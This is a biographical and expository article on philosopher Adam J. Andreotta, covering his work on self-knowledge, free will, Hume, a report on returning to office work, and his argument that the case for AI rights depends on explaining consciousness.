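# Adam J. Andreotta: philosopher of self-knowledge, AI rights and informed consent

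## Education and career in Western Australia

Adam J. Andreotta is a philosopher at Curtin University in Perth, Western Australia, where he teaches ethics to business students. His main subject is self-knowledge, which in philosophy means knowledge of one's own mental states, such as beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions. Much of the debate about self-knowledge concerns introspection, which is how people learn of their own mental states without observing their own behaviour.

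He has since also taken up two subjects in applied ethics, AI rights and informed consent. Supporters of AI rights hold that AIs, robots and other artefacts belong in the sphere of moral concern. In a 2020 paper (journal issue dated 2021), he argued that the case for this view cannot advance until a problem about consciousness is solved. The argument relies on the concepts of phenomenal consciousness, which is having subjective experiences, and moral status, which is mattering morally for one's own sake. Since then he has written mainly about informed consent, meaning intentional authorisation given with substantial understanding and without control by others. His book on consent to the use of personal data, *Rethinking Informed Consent in the Big Data Age*, came out in 2024 (copyright 2025).

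### From UWA to a business school

Andreotta took his doctorate at the University of Western Australia (UWA), also in Perth. His thesis was titled *First-Person Authority and its Limits*, after the standing a person has to be believed about their own present mental states. According to his profile on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, the thesis defended the transparency method, in which people find out whether they believe something by asking whether it is true. The date is less certain. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site with profiles of academics, gives 2018, which fits his UWA address on a 2016 article and the publication of his first journal paper on self-knowledge in 2019. Neither profile lists his supervisors or any post between the doctorate and Curtin.

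He was at Curtin University by 2021, when one of his papers listed the School of Management as his address. It is unclear which school he belonged to over the next year. The author note in *A Purpose-Focused Approach to Decisions About Returning to In-Person Office Work*, by Andreotta, Baldwin and colleagues (2022), lists him as teaching in the School of Media, Creative Arts and Social Inquiry in April. The slides for a talk on the same report, *Should You Return to In-Person Office Work?* (2022), from about June, list him in the business school's group for ethics and sustainability. He may have taught in both. By August 2026, Curtin's *Our people* page listed him as Lecturer and Specialisation Lead (Ethics) in the School of Management and Marketing.

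According to AcademicJobs, Andreotta teaches ethics, critical thinking and decision-making to undergraduates and Master of Business Administration (MBA) students. His co-authors on the office-work report had similar duties. Jacqueline Boaks taught ethics to commerce undergraduates and ethics with leadership to MBA students. Michael Baldwin, who had worked in procurement and on large government projects, taught ethics and career planning.

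### Free will

Andreotta's earliest listed article, *Sounds like Psychology to Me* (2016), appeared in *Limina*, a journal of historical and cultural studies. In it he asks whether free will is a question for philosophers or scientists. The title comes from a conversation in which he was describing psychological experiments to a colleague trained in engineering, who interrupted to ask what they had to do with philosophy. Eminent scientists have taken the same view in print. Stephen Hawking and Leonard Mlodinow declared in 2010 that "philosophy is dead", and the physicist Lawrence Krauss complained that science progresses and philosophy does not.

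Andreotta compares this view, that science should replace philosophy, with some more moderate ones. Ludwig Wittgenstein thought philosophers should clear up confusions in language. On the "armchair view", they look for truths that can be known without observation, as René Descartes did when he reasoned that he must exist in order to be deceived. On the "phase view", which Paul Churchland holds, philosophers work on a problem while it is unclear and hand it to scientists once someone can test it. Andreotta rejects only the replacement view outright. He thinks each of the others describes something philosophers sometimes need to do, but that it is a mistake to treat any one of them as the whole job.

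He borrows the term "boundary work" from sociologists and historians of science to describe his own position, and he takes the American philosopher and psychologist William James as his model. James compared philosophy and psychology to neighbouring plots whose owners quarrel over the fence, and advised his audience to think like a man who owns both.

Two examples then support the argument for boundary work. The neuroscientist David Eagleman describes a forty-year-old man, "Alex", who developed an obsession with child pornography and was found to have a large tumour in the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. The behaviour stopped when surgeons removed the tumour, came back about six months later when a piece they had missed regrew, and stopped again after a second operation. Eagleman concludes that the law should give up the notion of blameworthiness because nobody chooses their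 biology.

Andreotta replies that no brain scan can supply the premises of that argument. Somebody has to say what conditions a person must meet to deserve blame, whether responsibility for an act requires responsibility for the character behind it, and what compulsion is. If Alex resembled an alcoholic, who finds it very hard to stop but keeps some control, we might blame him for not seeking help sooner. If he resembled a sleepwalker, we might not blame him at all. Andreotta adds in a note that the philosopher Galen Strawson argues, without using any brain data, that moral responsibility is impossible because nobody can be the cause of themselves. This comparison weakens Eagleman's argument more than Andreotta suggests. If Strawson's argument works, the tumour adds nothing to it, and if it fails, the tumour may excuse Alex but doesn't make anyone else less responsible.

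His other example is an experiment that the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet published in 1985. Libet asked people to lift a finger or wrist whenever they felt the urge, and to note the time on a clock when the urge came. Electrodes on the scalp picked up preparatory brain activity, the "readiness potential", about 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Libet thought a person could still veto the movement. Eagleman objected that the veto might also be unconscious, and the psychologist Daniel Wegner suggested that the experience of willing might cause nothing.

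Andreotta questions how far the result reaches, without choosing between these readings. The philosopher Alfred Mele distinguishes proximal intentions, formed just before an act, from distal ones, such as deciding in January to spend New Year's Eve in Hawaii. Libet's subjects had only proximal intentions, which involve little conscious thought in ordinary life too. An act can also be intentional without conscious planning, which Andreotta illustrates with a case from Daniel Dennett. A serve by Venus Williams crosses the court in under 450 milliseconds, leaving her opponent almost no time to plan a return, but an opponent who has trained for that moment and wants to win still returns the ball intentionally.

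Another problem is what "free will" means. The biologist Jerry Coyne wrote that true free will would require people to step outside the structure of their brains and modify how it works. Andreotta agrees that nobody can do that, but doubts that this is what people ordinarily mean by free will. Shaun Nichols had proposed using surveys to find the everyday notion, whereas earlier philosophers consulted their own intuitions. Andreotta argues that a survey could show what people mean by free will but not what they ought to mean, and that if the everyday notion proved false, a revised one might still be worth adopting.

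Andreotta grants that his thesis may strike many readers as obvious. It is also rather loose as a general doctrine, since it rules out little besides replacement and includes no procedure for deciding which part of a question needs which method. His replies to Eagleman and Coyne are stronger, because there he can point to the exact step that the data do not support.

Ten years later, he returned to the term itself in "Should We Abandon the Term 'free will'?" (2026). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he argues that the term serves debates about free will badly because its connotations complicate them, though he calls the debates some of the most interesting and personal in philosophy. The proposal draws on the earlier article, where he noted that Dennett, too, took seriously the idea of getting rid of the term. He had also left open how far a revised notion could differ from the everyday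 one and still count as freedom. That question would matter much less without the term, but philosophers would still have to decide how much control people need over their acts before others may fairly praise or blame them. A defender of the old term could answer that any substitute will gather connotations of its own once people start to argue over it.

### Hume's scepticism

Andreotta is also interested in the history of philosophy, especially David Hume. In "Revisionism Gone Awry" (2020), he and a co-author argue that Hume's scepticism was pervasive and that its source was his empiricism. Hume traced all ideas to experience, and he argued that experience cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because any appeal to past success already assumes that it will. Earlier readers of his *Treatise of Human Nature* took him for a radical sceptic on such grounds. Revisionary interpreters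 have since disputed the nature and extent of his scepticism, but Andreotta and his co-author side with the earlier readers.

They concede that this reading faces an enormous problem, which is to explain how Hume could think causal reasoning irrational and still make claims about how people ought to reason. The *Treatise* contains a set of rules for judging causes and effects, and in his later essay on miracles Hume wrote that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence. A radical sceptic seems to have no standing to give such advice. This problem explains much of the appeal of the revisionary readings, because if Hume never condemned causal reasoning, he could recommend good examples of it without contradicting himself.

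### Returning to the office

The report on office work is further from academic philosophy than any of Andreotta's other publications. He wrote it with Baldwin, Boaks and Clifford Stagoll, a specialist in American pragmatism who had held senior management posts at Qantas and the mining company BHP. The John Curtin Institute of Public Policy published it in April 2022, when employers were deciding whether staff who had worked from home during the Covid-19 pandemic should return to the office.

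The report opens with four options from the management scholar Peter Cappelli: bring everyone back, make remote work permanent, mix the two, or wait and see what leading firms do. Andreotta and colleagues find the usual reasons for each option poor. Apple's and Google's policies had changed or were disputed, so there was no settled example to follow. Most arguments on either side were based on what suited the person making them. These interests conflict, and satisfying them may harm the organisation or the town around it.

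In their place the report offers a method from Aristotle, who held that everything has a *telos*, an ultimate purpose, and that lesser purposes serve higher ones. A knife is for cutting, so a knife made of jelly is a bad knife. The method has four steps:

1. Agree on the purpose of the organisation.
2. Work out what each role contributes to that purpose.
3. List the tasks that make up the contribution.
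4. Ask of each task whether it needs an office.

An accountant in business alone can easily work remotely, since she can prepare reports and advise clients from home. The case of a civil design engineer is less clear. She can gather information and draw up plans anywhere, but she may work better beside a draftsperson, and a site visit may reveal poor maintenance that the design brief did not mention. A training manager at BHP probably needs a mixture of remote and on-site work. She can get training plans approved remotely, but the final test of a haul-truck driver requires an experienced trainer in the cab.

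Williams (2022) reported the method in *How do you decide if your employees should return to the office?*, an article for an Australian news site that covers the not-for-profit sector. It appeared on 2 June, as news broke that Elon Musk had told Tesla's staff to return to the office or leave.

The first step is the weak point. The report accepts that there is no objectively correct statement of an organisation's purpose. A salmon farm might exist to provide food, produce high-quality fish, make a profit or set an example of sustainable aquaculture. The report also says that employees' preferences should count for a lot if office work exists for their dignity and self-sufficiency, but that profitability comes first if it exists for profit. Yet it recommends discussing purpose partly on the grounds that no party has a vested interest at that level. Its own examples show that the parties do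 have one, since the choice of purpose can settle who gets their way. A manager and a commuter could repeat their dispute while drafting the mission statement.

Their best reply is that a purpose, once agreed, binds both sides. A manager who refuses a request to work from home must then give a reason that the employee can check, and they can repeat the procedure when the technology or the business changes. This is an advantage over a three-day-a-week rule based on gut feeling. Whether it also produces the harmony predicted in the report still needs to be tested, since the three worked examples are illustrations, not workplace trials.

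## Self-knowledge: how people know their own minds, and where they fail

Andreotta's doctoral thesis defended the transparency method, and much of his later work concerns how widely it applies. His standard example is the belief that Socrates was a Greek philosopher. Someone who wonders whether they believe this can instead ask, "Was Socrates a Greek philosopher?" They answer by thinking about Socrates and ancient Greece, and if they judge that he was one, they can conclude that they believe it. Philosophers call the method transparent because the person looks through the question about their mind to a question about the world, without searching their mind for the belief.

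David Armstrong and William Lycan defended the rival "inner sense" view, that people detect their mental states with something like an internal scanner. Gareth Evans rejected this picture in 1982. He wrote that to answer whether he thought there would be a third world war, he would attend to the same facts as he would to answer whether there would be one. Richard Moran later developed this idea by stressing the role of reason. In his account, people know what they believe by considering what is true. Alex Byrne also accepts the method but treats it as an inference from a fact about the world to a conclusion about one's mind. Andreotta sympathizes with Moran's view.

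The method works only if the two questions are linked in some way, since many things are true that nobody believes. Andreotta finds the link in Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe it" sounds absurd, yet it could be true, because the weather doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. The absurdity disappears if the speaker is talking about someone else's belief, or about what they believed last week.

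Andreotta's *Extending the Transparency Method beyond Belief* (2020) explains this by claiming that a speaker who asserts the first half judges that it is raining, and that judging something to be true already means believing it. The speaker therefore implies a contradiction without stating one. But people can also have unconscious beliefs that they have never judged to be true, and they may have to observe their own behaviour to discover them.

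### Confabulation

According to his PhilPeople profile, Andreotta also studies how people fail to know themselves, particularly when they confabulate, which means sincerely giving a false account of their own mental states or reasons. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks such cases show that people never introspect their beliefs and intentions, but work them out from their sensations, behaviour and circumstances, much as they work out what other people think.

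Some of the evidence comes from experiments on "choice blindness". A participant chooses between two options, such as photographs of two faces, and the experimenter secretly hands over the one they turned down and asks why they chose it. Participants often miss the switch and give reasons for a choice they never made. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson and colleagues (2006) compared these reasons with those people gave when there was no switch. They used word counts and a statistical measure of similarity in meaning, and found very few differences. If people normally learned their reasons by introspection and invented them only when tricked, the two sets ought to differ more. But a participant may be wrong about why they chose a face and still be right that they like the one in their hand.

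Another case involves Joe, a "split-brain" patient whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. As Peters recounts in a critique of Carruthers, experimenters flashed Joe's right hemisphere an instruction to walk. Joe explained that he wanted to go to the house to get a Coke. Carruthers argues that Joe thought he was introspecting an intention, and that for all anyone knows the rest of us are in the same position.

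Carruthers adds that the errors follow a pattern. In an essay for the National Humanities Center, *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011), he wrote that they "directly parallel" the errors people make about others, as one would expect if people used the same method in both cases. Errors alone would not prove this, since a faculty of introspection could exist and sometimes fail.

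Andreotta disputes this second claim in *Confabulation does not undermine introspection for propositional attitudes* (2019; journal issue dated 2021). Propositional attitudes are states such as believing, wanting or intending that something be so. In *Confabulation and Introspection* (2020), a blog post on the article, he accepts that people sometimes misreport their attitudes but argues that the patterns Carruthers finds in the data do not exist. If he is right, confabulation shows only that introspection is fallible, which its defenders can accept.

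Carruthers has a good answer, because his theory never depended on confabulation alone. He also cites research on autism and schizophrenia, and brain scans of people thinking about themselves and others. In the online discussion of his essay, Carruthers (2011) described his case as an inference to the best explanation of all the evidence, so a reply to one part of it cannot settle the matter. Andreotta later added that people notice no particular sensations when they find out what they believe, and so have nothing to interpret. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Carruthers also counts behaviour and circumstances as cues and thinks the interpreting can be unconscious.

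### Beyond belief

A different objection, which philosophers call the generality problem, is that the transparency method works only for belief. The method has a person answer "Do I believe it?" by asking "Is it true?" David Finkelstein, and Shaun Nichols with Stephen Stich, concluded that no question about the world plays the same role for "Do I want it?" For example, two people can agree on every fact about Hawaii although only one wants to go there.

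Andreotta tries to solve this problem by supplying the missing questions. Judging that something is true is enough for believing it. For each of the other attitudes, he looks for something that is likewise enough for having that attitude, and turns it into a question. In the table, P stands for any statement.

| Question about the mind | Question that replaces it |
|---|---|
| Do I believe that P? | Is P true? |
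| Do I desire that P? | Would P bring me pleasure or satisfaction? |
| Do I intend to do this? | Am I committed to doing this? |
| Do I wish that P? | Would P bring me pleasure or satisfaction, and is P unlikely or impossible? |

He reached these questions by criticizing earlier ones. For desire, Jordi Fernández had suggested asking whether a party would be fun, but Andreotta objects that someone can want to give $100 to disaster relief without expecting any fun. Byrne had suggested asking whether something is "a desirable option". Andreotta thinks this just restates the question of whether one desires it, like trying to learn whether one believes that Jane is honest by asking whether her honesty is believable. On his own account, if James judges that a night at the karaoke bar would bring him pleasure, then James wants to go, and this desire explains why he is disappointed if he stays at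 home to study.

Byrne proposed that people learn whether they intend to do something by asking "Will I do it?" Andreotta's counterexample is a graduate student who is sure she will be nervous during her first conference talk but doesn't intend to be, and is doing all she can to prevent it. Sarah Paul's proposal, that people learn what they intend by making a decision, suits new intentions better than old ones, since someone who has already booked a summer trip has nothing left to decide. Commitment covers both new and old intentions. It also passes Andreotta's test that denying the attitude should sound as absurd as Moore's sentence. "I am committed to passing the exam, but I don't intend to" sounds absurd, whereas "I will fail the exam, but I don't intend to" sounds natural.

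Robert Nozick's "experience machine" is a hard case for the account of desire. The machine would give a person any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, so they seem to foresee pleasure without wanting it. Andreotta answers that they do have some desire to plug in, but that it is outweighed by others, such as the desire for truth or to help real friends. This answer is consistent, but it makes the account very hard to test, because he can find a hidden desire in every apparent counterexample, such as a severely depressed person who might expect to enjoy a concert and still feel no desire to go.

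The new questions may also not be about the world, since they contain the words "me" and "I". Andreotta grants that answering them takes memory, prediction and sometimes a decision. But he says the same is true of Evans's question about the war, and that in each case the person attends to the object of the attitude, not the attitude itself. This reply works better for desire than for intention. Someone who asks whether a night out would be enjoyable is thinking about the night out, but someone who asks whether they are committed to going is thinking about themselves. Andreotta explains both intention and commitment in terms of planning and genuine effort, so his objection to Byrne, that the question only renames the attitude, seems to apply to his own account too.

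### Agentialism

Moran's emphasis on reason leads to another dispute, between agentialists and empiricists. Agentialists hold that, in the central cases, people know what they believe, desire and intend by exercising rational agency, which means making up their minds in light of reasons. Empiricists agree that reason matters in general but think ordinary empirical justification is always enough for self-knowledge.

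Andreotta (2021) defends agentialism in *More than Just a Passing Cognitive Show* (journal issue dated 2022). He argues that if people could learn their attitudes only in the way empiricists describe, they would be estranged from them, as if watching films of their own inner lives. People are not usually estranged in this way, so he concludes that empiricism fails. The argument covers only attitudes that people hold for reasons, good or bad, and not pains or the belief that one is seeing a blue sky. The article grew out of his thesis, which Miri Albahari and Nin Kirkham supervised.

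He allows that estrangement sometimes happens. One of his examples is the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists use to measure automatic associations. Based on such a test, a person might accept that they have an attitude they do not endorse. They would then know about it much as they might know about a stranger's attitude. Moran makes a similar point about intention. When someone says what they are going to do, asking for their evidence is usually out of place, because they are relying on reasons for acting.

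The title comes from the empiricist Brie Gertler, who responds to the charge that empiricists portray people as "mere observers of a passing cognitive show". Andreotta finds her response unsuccessful. But empiricists can reply that the argument fails to distinguish forming an attitude from knowing about it. A woman may decide for good reasons that a policy is unjust, which makes her the author of that belief, but her knowledge that she holds it may depend on some further awareness of it. If she were estranged from the belief, the fault would then lie in how she relates to it, not in her justification for saying that she has it. To meet this reply, Andreotta needs to show that agency contributes to the knowledge itself. *Mental agency and rational subjectivity* (Campbell and Greenberg, 2023) challenges agentialism about knowledge of one's beliefs as part of a wider case against explaining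 the mind in terms of mental agency.

### Emotions

Andreotta does not think all self-knowledge works the same way, and emotions are his main exception. In *Partial First-Person Authority* (2023; journal issue dated 2024), he sets two conditions for first-person authority. People must know their own states in a way that others cannot, and their reports of those states must be more likely to be true than other people's. Pain meets both conditions because only the sufferer feels it, but he argues that emotions meet them only in part.

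Andreotta starts with two theories that he thinks fail here. Byrne's transparency rule for disgust is roughly that if something is disgusting and produces disgust reactions in you, you should believe that you feel disgust at it. Andreotta replies that mouldy bread appearing disgusting to someone is the same thing as it disgusting them, so they would already need to know that they feel disgust to apply the rule.

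The other theory is Dorit Bar-On's "neo-expressivism". On her view, a person who says "I'm angry" expresses anger directly, as they might by clenching their fists, rather than reporting something they have found out. Mistakes therefore never come from misreading evidence. For example, a patient who cries "This hurts!" before the dentist has touched the tooth expresses pain without being in pain.

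Andreotta thinks mistakes about emotions often look like misreadings. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, went on a date with a man she had thought she wasn't attracted to. When her face flushed and her stomach fluttered, she decided she was attracted to him after all. But she had the flu, and she went home, threw up and spent a week in bed.

Two well-known experiments offer weak support for the same conclusion. In 1962 Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer injected people with adrenaline. The subjects reported euphoria in happy company and anger in angry company, but later researchers had trouble replicating the result. In a 1974 study by Donald Dutton and Arthur Aron, a female confederate gave her phone number to men who had just crossed a bridge. Men who had crossed a rickety bridge were more likely to call her than men who had crossed a sturdy one. The men from the rickety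 bridge may have mistaken a racing heart for attraction. The bridge may also have really changed their emotions, in which case they made no mistake, and Andreotta grants that the question is open.

Andreotta accepts Barrett's idea that people give meaning to their sensations according to context. The same ache in the stomach can be anxiety in a doctor's office and hunger in a restaurant. He rejects her further claim that people construct their emotions in this way rather than discover them. Suppose John becomes rude to his colleague Max after Max is promoted. The other staff can see that John is jealous before he realises it himself, and he can learn it from them. If John were not jealous until he interpreted his feelings that way, his colleagues would have had no jealousy to notice.

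Authority over emotions is "partial" because only part of the process is private. In Proust's novel, Marcel realises that he loves Albertine when her absence makes him suffer. Quassim Cassam treats this as an inference from the suffering to the love. Andreotta agrees but adds that only Marcel can feel the suffering. Marcel therefore has better evidence than anyone else, but he must still interpret it, as an observer must interpret his behaviour.

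Andreotta takes his positive evidence from two studies by Lauri Nummenmaa and colleagues. In the first, from 2014, Finnish, Swedish and Taiwanese participants coloured in outlines of the body to show where they felt each emotion. They placed anger in the head, stomach and shoulders, for example, and happiness all over. The second, from 2018, covered 100 emotions and other states and also found characteristic locations. These maps show that bodily feelings accompany emotions, but not that people identify emotions by those feelings, since a participant could have known straight away that they were angry and only then noticed where they felt it.

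Andreotta claims that people *always* have to interpret when they identify their emotions. A critic could accept every case of misreading and still say that people interpret their emotions on some occasions and introspect them on others. Andreotta replies that a second method is superfluous if interpretation alone can explain the facts. He acknowledges that he borrows this argument from Carruthers, who also uses it against introspection of beliefs. Andreotta can keep it from applying to beliefs only if the errors form a pattern for emotions and not for other attitudes, so the 2023 paper depends heavily on the 2019 one.

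Andreotta also considers the objection that interpreting one's own feelings is introspection because it happens inside the mind. De Vlieger and Giustina gave an account of this kind in 2022, in which people classify their feelings by "reflective introspection". Andreotta answers that a process can happen internally without being introspective. A woman who interprets her pounding heart and her urge to jump as joy is doing the same sort of interpreting as a friend who watches her. The disagreement is partly about the word "introspection", since on both accounts she feels something first and classifies it afterwards.

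### Doubts about authority

In *Is There Anything to the Authority Thesis?* (2018), Wolfgang Barz doubts that anyone can say what first-person authority is. He sets three requirements for it: many reports of one's own mental states must have it, reports of other people's mental states must lack it, and it must be puzzling enough to call for philosophy. He argues that no description of it is both true and interesting.

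If authority means that listeners cannot rationally doubt a sincere report, Barz has a counterexample. In an initiation trick, the victim expects a red-hot poker, but her tormentors press an ice cube against her stomach. She shouts that she is in pain, and they have good reason to doubt it. If authority instead means that listeners may believe a report as long as they have no reason to doubt it, then Peggy's report that Susan has a toothache seems to have as much authority as Susan's own.

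Doyle (2021) accepted the three requirements and tried to meet them. He proposed that a listener who rejects someone's report about their own mind needs both evidence that it is false and an explanation of how the speaker went wrong. Barz (2023), in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, replied with an example adapted from Eric Schwitzgebel. Ralph, a professor, says he believes that men and women are equally intelligent but consistently treats women as less intelligent. His colleagues can't tell whether he is lying or deceiving himself. Doyle's proposal would require them to take his word for it, which seems wrong.

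Benjamin Winokur suggested that Susan's own word gives a listener more justification than Peggy's. Barz answered that the two reports must give equal justification, because the listener would need the same further evidence, such as Susan's groans, a decayed tooth and a brain scan, to reach the highest degree of justification in either case. This assumes that each piece of evidence adds the same amount of justification whichever report came first, which Winokur disputes.

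Barz considers how listeners should treat what people say and sets aside how well people know their own minds. Andreotta's two conditions from 2023 are about self-knowledge, so they could hold even if Barz is right. But first-person authority, in the ordinary sense of a standing to be believed, still needs a description that meets Barz's requirements.

### The volume with Winokur

Andreotta and Winokur edited *New Perspectives on Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2025), though they disagree about a good deal. In *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, Winokur (2021) defended a neo-expressivist account of authority, the kind that Andreotta rejects for emotions. He also argued that, for suitably placed people, knowledge of an attitude is built into the attitude. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, their joint introduction covers theories on which people "must, or can" look outward to know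 their minds. The distinction matters because if people can but need not look outward, an inner sense might work alongside the transparency method.

In his own chapter, "Transparency, Moore's Paradox, and the Concept of Belief", Andreotta defends the "output thesis", that conscious judgments give rise to occurrent beliefs (beliefs active in the mind at the time). He presents it as independent support for the transparency method and an independent explanation of Moore's paradox. In 2020 he had argued the other way, using the absurdity of Moore's sentence to support the link between judgment and belief. He had also denied that judging causes believing, arguing that judging amounts to believing just as shouting angrily amounts to yelling. "Give rise to" sounds more like causation, which would make it easier for a judgment to occur without the belief.

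Christopher Peacocke described a case in which it does seem to break. A woman judges, for excellent reasons, that foreign degrees are as good as those from her own country, but her hiring decisions show that she doesn't really believe it. Andreotta could say that she has the occurrent belief while she is judging and that a contrary disposition takes over when she reads applications. She would then learn from the transparency method what she believes while judging, but not which attitude guides her hiring decisions.

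## The 2020 argument that AI rights depend on explaining consciousness

Andreotta was still publishing papers on human self-knowledge when he also took up AI, where the main question is whether there is a mind at all. *The hard problem of AI rights* appeared online in the journal *AI & Society* on 30 May 2020. The title alludes to the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why certain physical states, such as brain states, give rise to experience. A neuroscientist could trace every step between light reaching someone's eye and their saying "red" and still be unable to explain why seeing red feels like anything.

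Andreotta believes that AIs could have rights, but that this problem is holding up the case for them. In outline, he argues as follows:

1. The possible grounds for AI rights include superintelligence, empathy and a capacity for consciousness.
2. Superintelligence and empathy are both poor grounds.
3. A capacity for consciousness is necessary, because AI rights should protect AIs from bad experiences.
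4. To decide whether a particular AI has rights, people therefore need to know whether it is conscious.
5. The similarities that justify belief in animal consciousness do not carry over to AIs.
6. Without those similarities, people need an explanation of how physical states give rise to experience.
7. Nobody has such an explanation, so the case for AI rights is stuck.

### Three possible grounds

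Andreotta argues that superintelligence, meaning intelligence far beyond that of humans, is not enough to give an AI rights. Even if the AI pleaded for them, its plea would not express anything it felt if it had no experiences. A robot vacuum cleaner that announces "Please charge Roomba" doesn't mind running out of power. It is playing an audio file that a programmer uploaded. He sees no reason why a machine should gain rights merely because it can answer questions with a more complex set of sounds.

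An advanced AI is not much like a vacuum cleaner, since it composes its own sentences and may have goals that it could not achieve once switched off. But Andreotta is supposing that the AI feels nothing, so how it produces the words makes little difference. The AI's goals are the more important difference, and Andreotta thinks a goal can't count morally when nobody feels anything about it. The vacuum cleaner example illustrates this belief more than it supports it.

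His case for separating intelligence from consciousness is stronger. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) also treats intelligence as a matter of what a system can do, which leaves open whether it feels anything. Basing moral status on intelligence would imply that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities deserve less moral regard than ordinary adults. Schwitzgebel's *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) notes that most philosophers reject this view.

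Andreotta argues that empathy easily leads to injustice. People find it harder to empathise with those who are different from them, and they often make mistakes when they imagine being somebody else. He describes a "zombie" robot that looks and acts like a human but has no experiences. If it had a back story, people would naturally sympathise with it when someone denied it rights.

Some evidence supports him on this. Schwitzgebel cites studies by Kate Darling in which people were reluctant to smash little robot bugs that had names, and adds that soldiers have buried battlefield robots and even risked their lives for them. According to *Robots and AI are not one moral category* (2026), people infer minds from outward cues, and these inferences shape their moral judgements. A conscious program with no face or voice would give them very few such cues.

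Andreotta says the aim should be to improve the experiences of AIs, which means eliminating their unnecessary suffering. An AI without experiences cannot suffer, so rights would have nothing to protect. This makes consciousness necessary for rights but not sufficient. An AI might see colours without anything ever feeling good or bad to it, and Dung (2022) notes in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status is Flawed* that many people think only experiences that feel good or bad are relevant to moral status.

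Suppose a hospital has two equally intelligent care robots, and each says, "Please don't switch me off. I'm frightened." One is frightened and the other feels nothing. If rights depend on intelligence, the robots have equal claims. If rights depend on our empathy, the robot with the more appealing face has the better claim, and it may be the one that feels nothing. On Andreotta's view, only the frightened robot can be a victim, but because both say the same words, the staff don't know which one that is.

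### Why animals are an easier case

Nobody has solved the hard problem for animals either, yet few people doubt that dogs feel pain. Andreotta's explanation is that animals share much of our evolutionary history, have brains that work in similar ways to ours, and react to the world much as we do. A robot that yelps like a dog whose paw has been trodden on may have only that behaviour in common with us.

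Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, drew a similar contrast in Undark's *The Ethical Puzzle of Sentient AI* (2023). He finds the inference entirely reasonable for animals that evolved as humans did and have similar nervous systems. With AI, nobody knows whether experience requires a nervous system or could also occur in silicon. Birch also describes a "gaming problem": developers train some AIs on trillions of words to mimic human behaviour, so the usual signs of feeling, including a yelp, are poor evidence because these AIs may show them whether or not they feel anything.

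Some researchers argue that if a robot rat showed every sign of pain that scientists accept in a real rat, it would be arbitrary to accept those signs in the rat but not in the robot. According to the Ethics Blog, Kathinka Evers replies that the cases differ because the real rat is alive. If consciousness depends on life, one can consistently accept the rat's pain and doubt the robot's.

Andreotta does not go as far as Evers. He thinks it would be "humancentric" to suppose that something could be conscious only if its parts interacted in nearly the same way as those of a human brain. Neurons may produce consciousness in one way, and there could be countless others. So a machine's lack of resemblance to humans does not show that it is unconscious, although it removes the usual reason for thinking it conscious.

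He recommends work on the hard problem, partly to make sure that AIs are not suffering. Until someone solves it, he assumes that AIs similar to humans are more likely to be conscious than those with very different designs. This is sensible if the AIs work like humans internally, but if they only talk and look like humans, the assumption can lead to the same mistakes that he finds in empathy. Even comparing internal designs would favour familiar minds over any that arose in the other ways he considers possible.

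The contrast between AI and animals may also become less sharp. Researchers have mapped the nervous systems of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and the larval fruit fly, and programs can emulate such wiring. An emulation would lack the animal's body and living cells but would share much of its organisation. Anyone who thinks that flies are conscious would then have to decide which of these features are their reasons for thinking so.

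### Whether rights must wait for an explanation

Andreotta argues from the need to know whether an AI is conscious to the need to explain consciousness, but these are different needs. People knew that aspirin relieved pain long before anyone could explain how. Similarly, if scientists knew which physical states come with experience, they could tell which AIs have it without knowing why those states feel like anything.

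In his defence, scientists would have to learn this from humans and other animals, in which complex information processing always occurs in living tissue. Experiments on them cannot easily show whether the processing would be enough without the tissue, which is what people need to know about AIs. A good explanation of consciousness might settle the question.

However, explaining human consciousness might not settle whether an AI is conscious. If consciousness can arise in countless ways, as Andreotta suggests, then an explanation of how neurons produce it might reveal nothing about silicon systems. He needs a theory that covers every kind of system, not just humans. Even without one, evidence could make it more or less likely that a given AI is conscious, so his argument works better against certainty about AI consciousness than against reasonable estimates of its likelihood.

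Sentience Institute's *The moral consideration of artificial entities appendix*, which accompanies a literature review, summarises Andreotta's view that AIs should have rights "only if they have the capacity for consciousness" but does not respond to it. Leonard Dung and Eric Schwitzgebel discuss the same difficulty at length without citing him.

Dung defends the part of the argument that makes consciousness central. He responds to the "epistemic objection" that people should assign moral status by some other feature because they cannot tell who is sentient, by which he means capable of having conscious experiences of any kind. He replies that this confuses what grounds moral status with a criterion for recognising it. Something is water because it is H2O, but people usually recognise water because it is clear, tasteless and odourless. Those features are useful only because they indicate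 H2O.

Assigning moral status to anything that can hold a conversation would not provide an alternative to sentience, because either conversation reliably indicates sentience, in which case people can detect sentience after all, or the test will pick out the wrong beings. Dung accepts that despair would be the rational response if science could never detect sentience. But he assumes that sentience is the basis of moral status, and he admits that this view rests mainly on a deep-seated intuition, so his argument cannot persuade anyone who lacks that intuition.

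### Grounds other than experience

One view Dung criticises is John Danaher's "ethical behaviourism". Danaher accepts that sentience may be what ultimately matters, but he thinks behaviour gives people enough reason to act. If a robot behaves roughly like beings that already have moral status, people should treat it as having that status too. The hospital would then have to treat its two robots alike. This policy is workable, but it gives a robot that feels nothing the same protection as one that is frightened.

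Others deny that moral status depends on what a being is like inside. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, object that traditional frameworks rely on human-centred criteria, such as rationality, sentience and membership of a species. According to Dung, David Gunkel argued in earlier work that moral status should instead depend on people's observable relationships with a being and their responses to it. On this view, if patients had come to treat a care robot as a companion, it would have a stronger claim to moral status, and the staff would not need to know what it felt.

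Andreotta's criticism of empathy also applies to relational approaches, which Schwitzgebel suspects are especially vulnerable to distortion by superficial features. Müller (2021), in *Is it time for robot rights?*, finds both the relational turn and the appeal to behaviour unmotivated and their consequences highly problematic. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh can fairly say that criteria modelled on humans are also biased. But a suffering robot locked in a storeroom would have no relationships, and it is hard to believe that its suffering would not matter.

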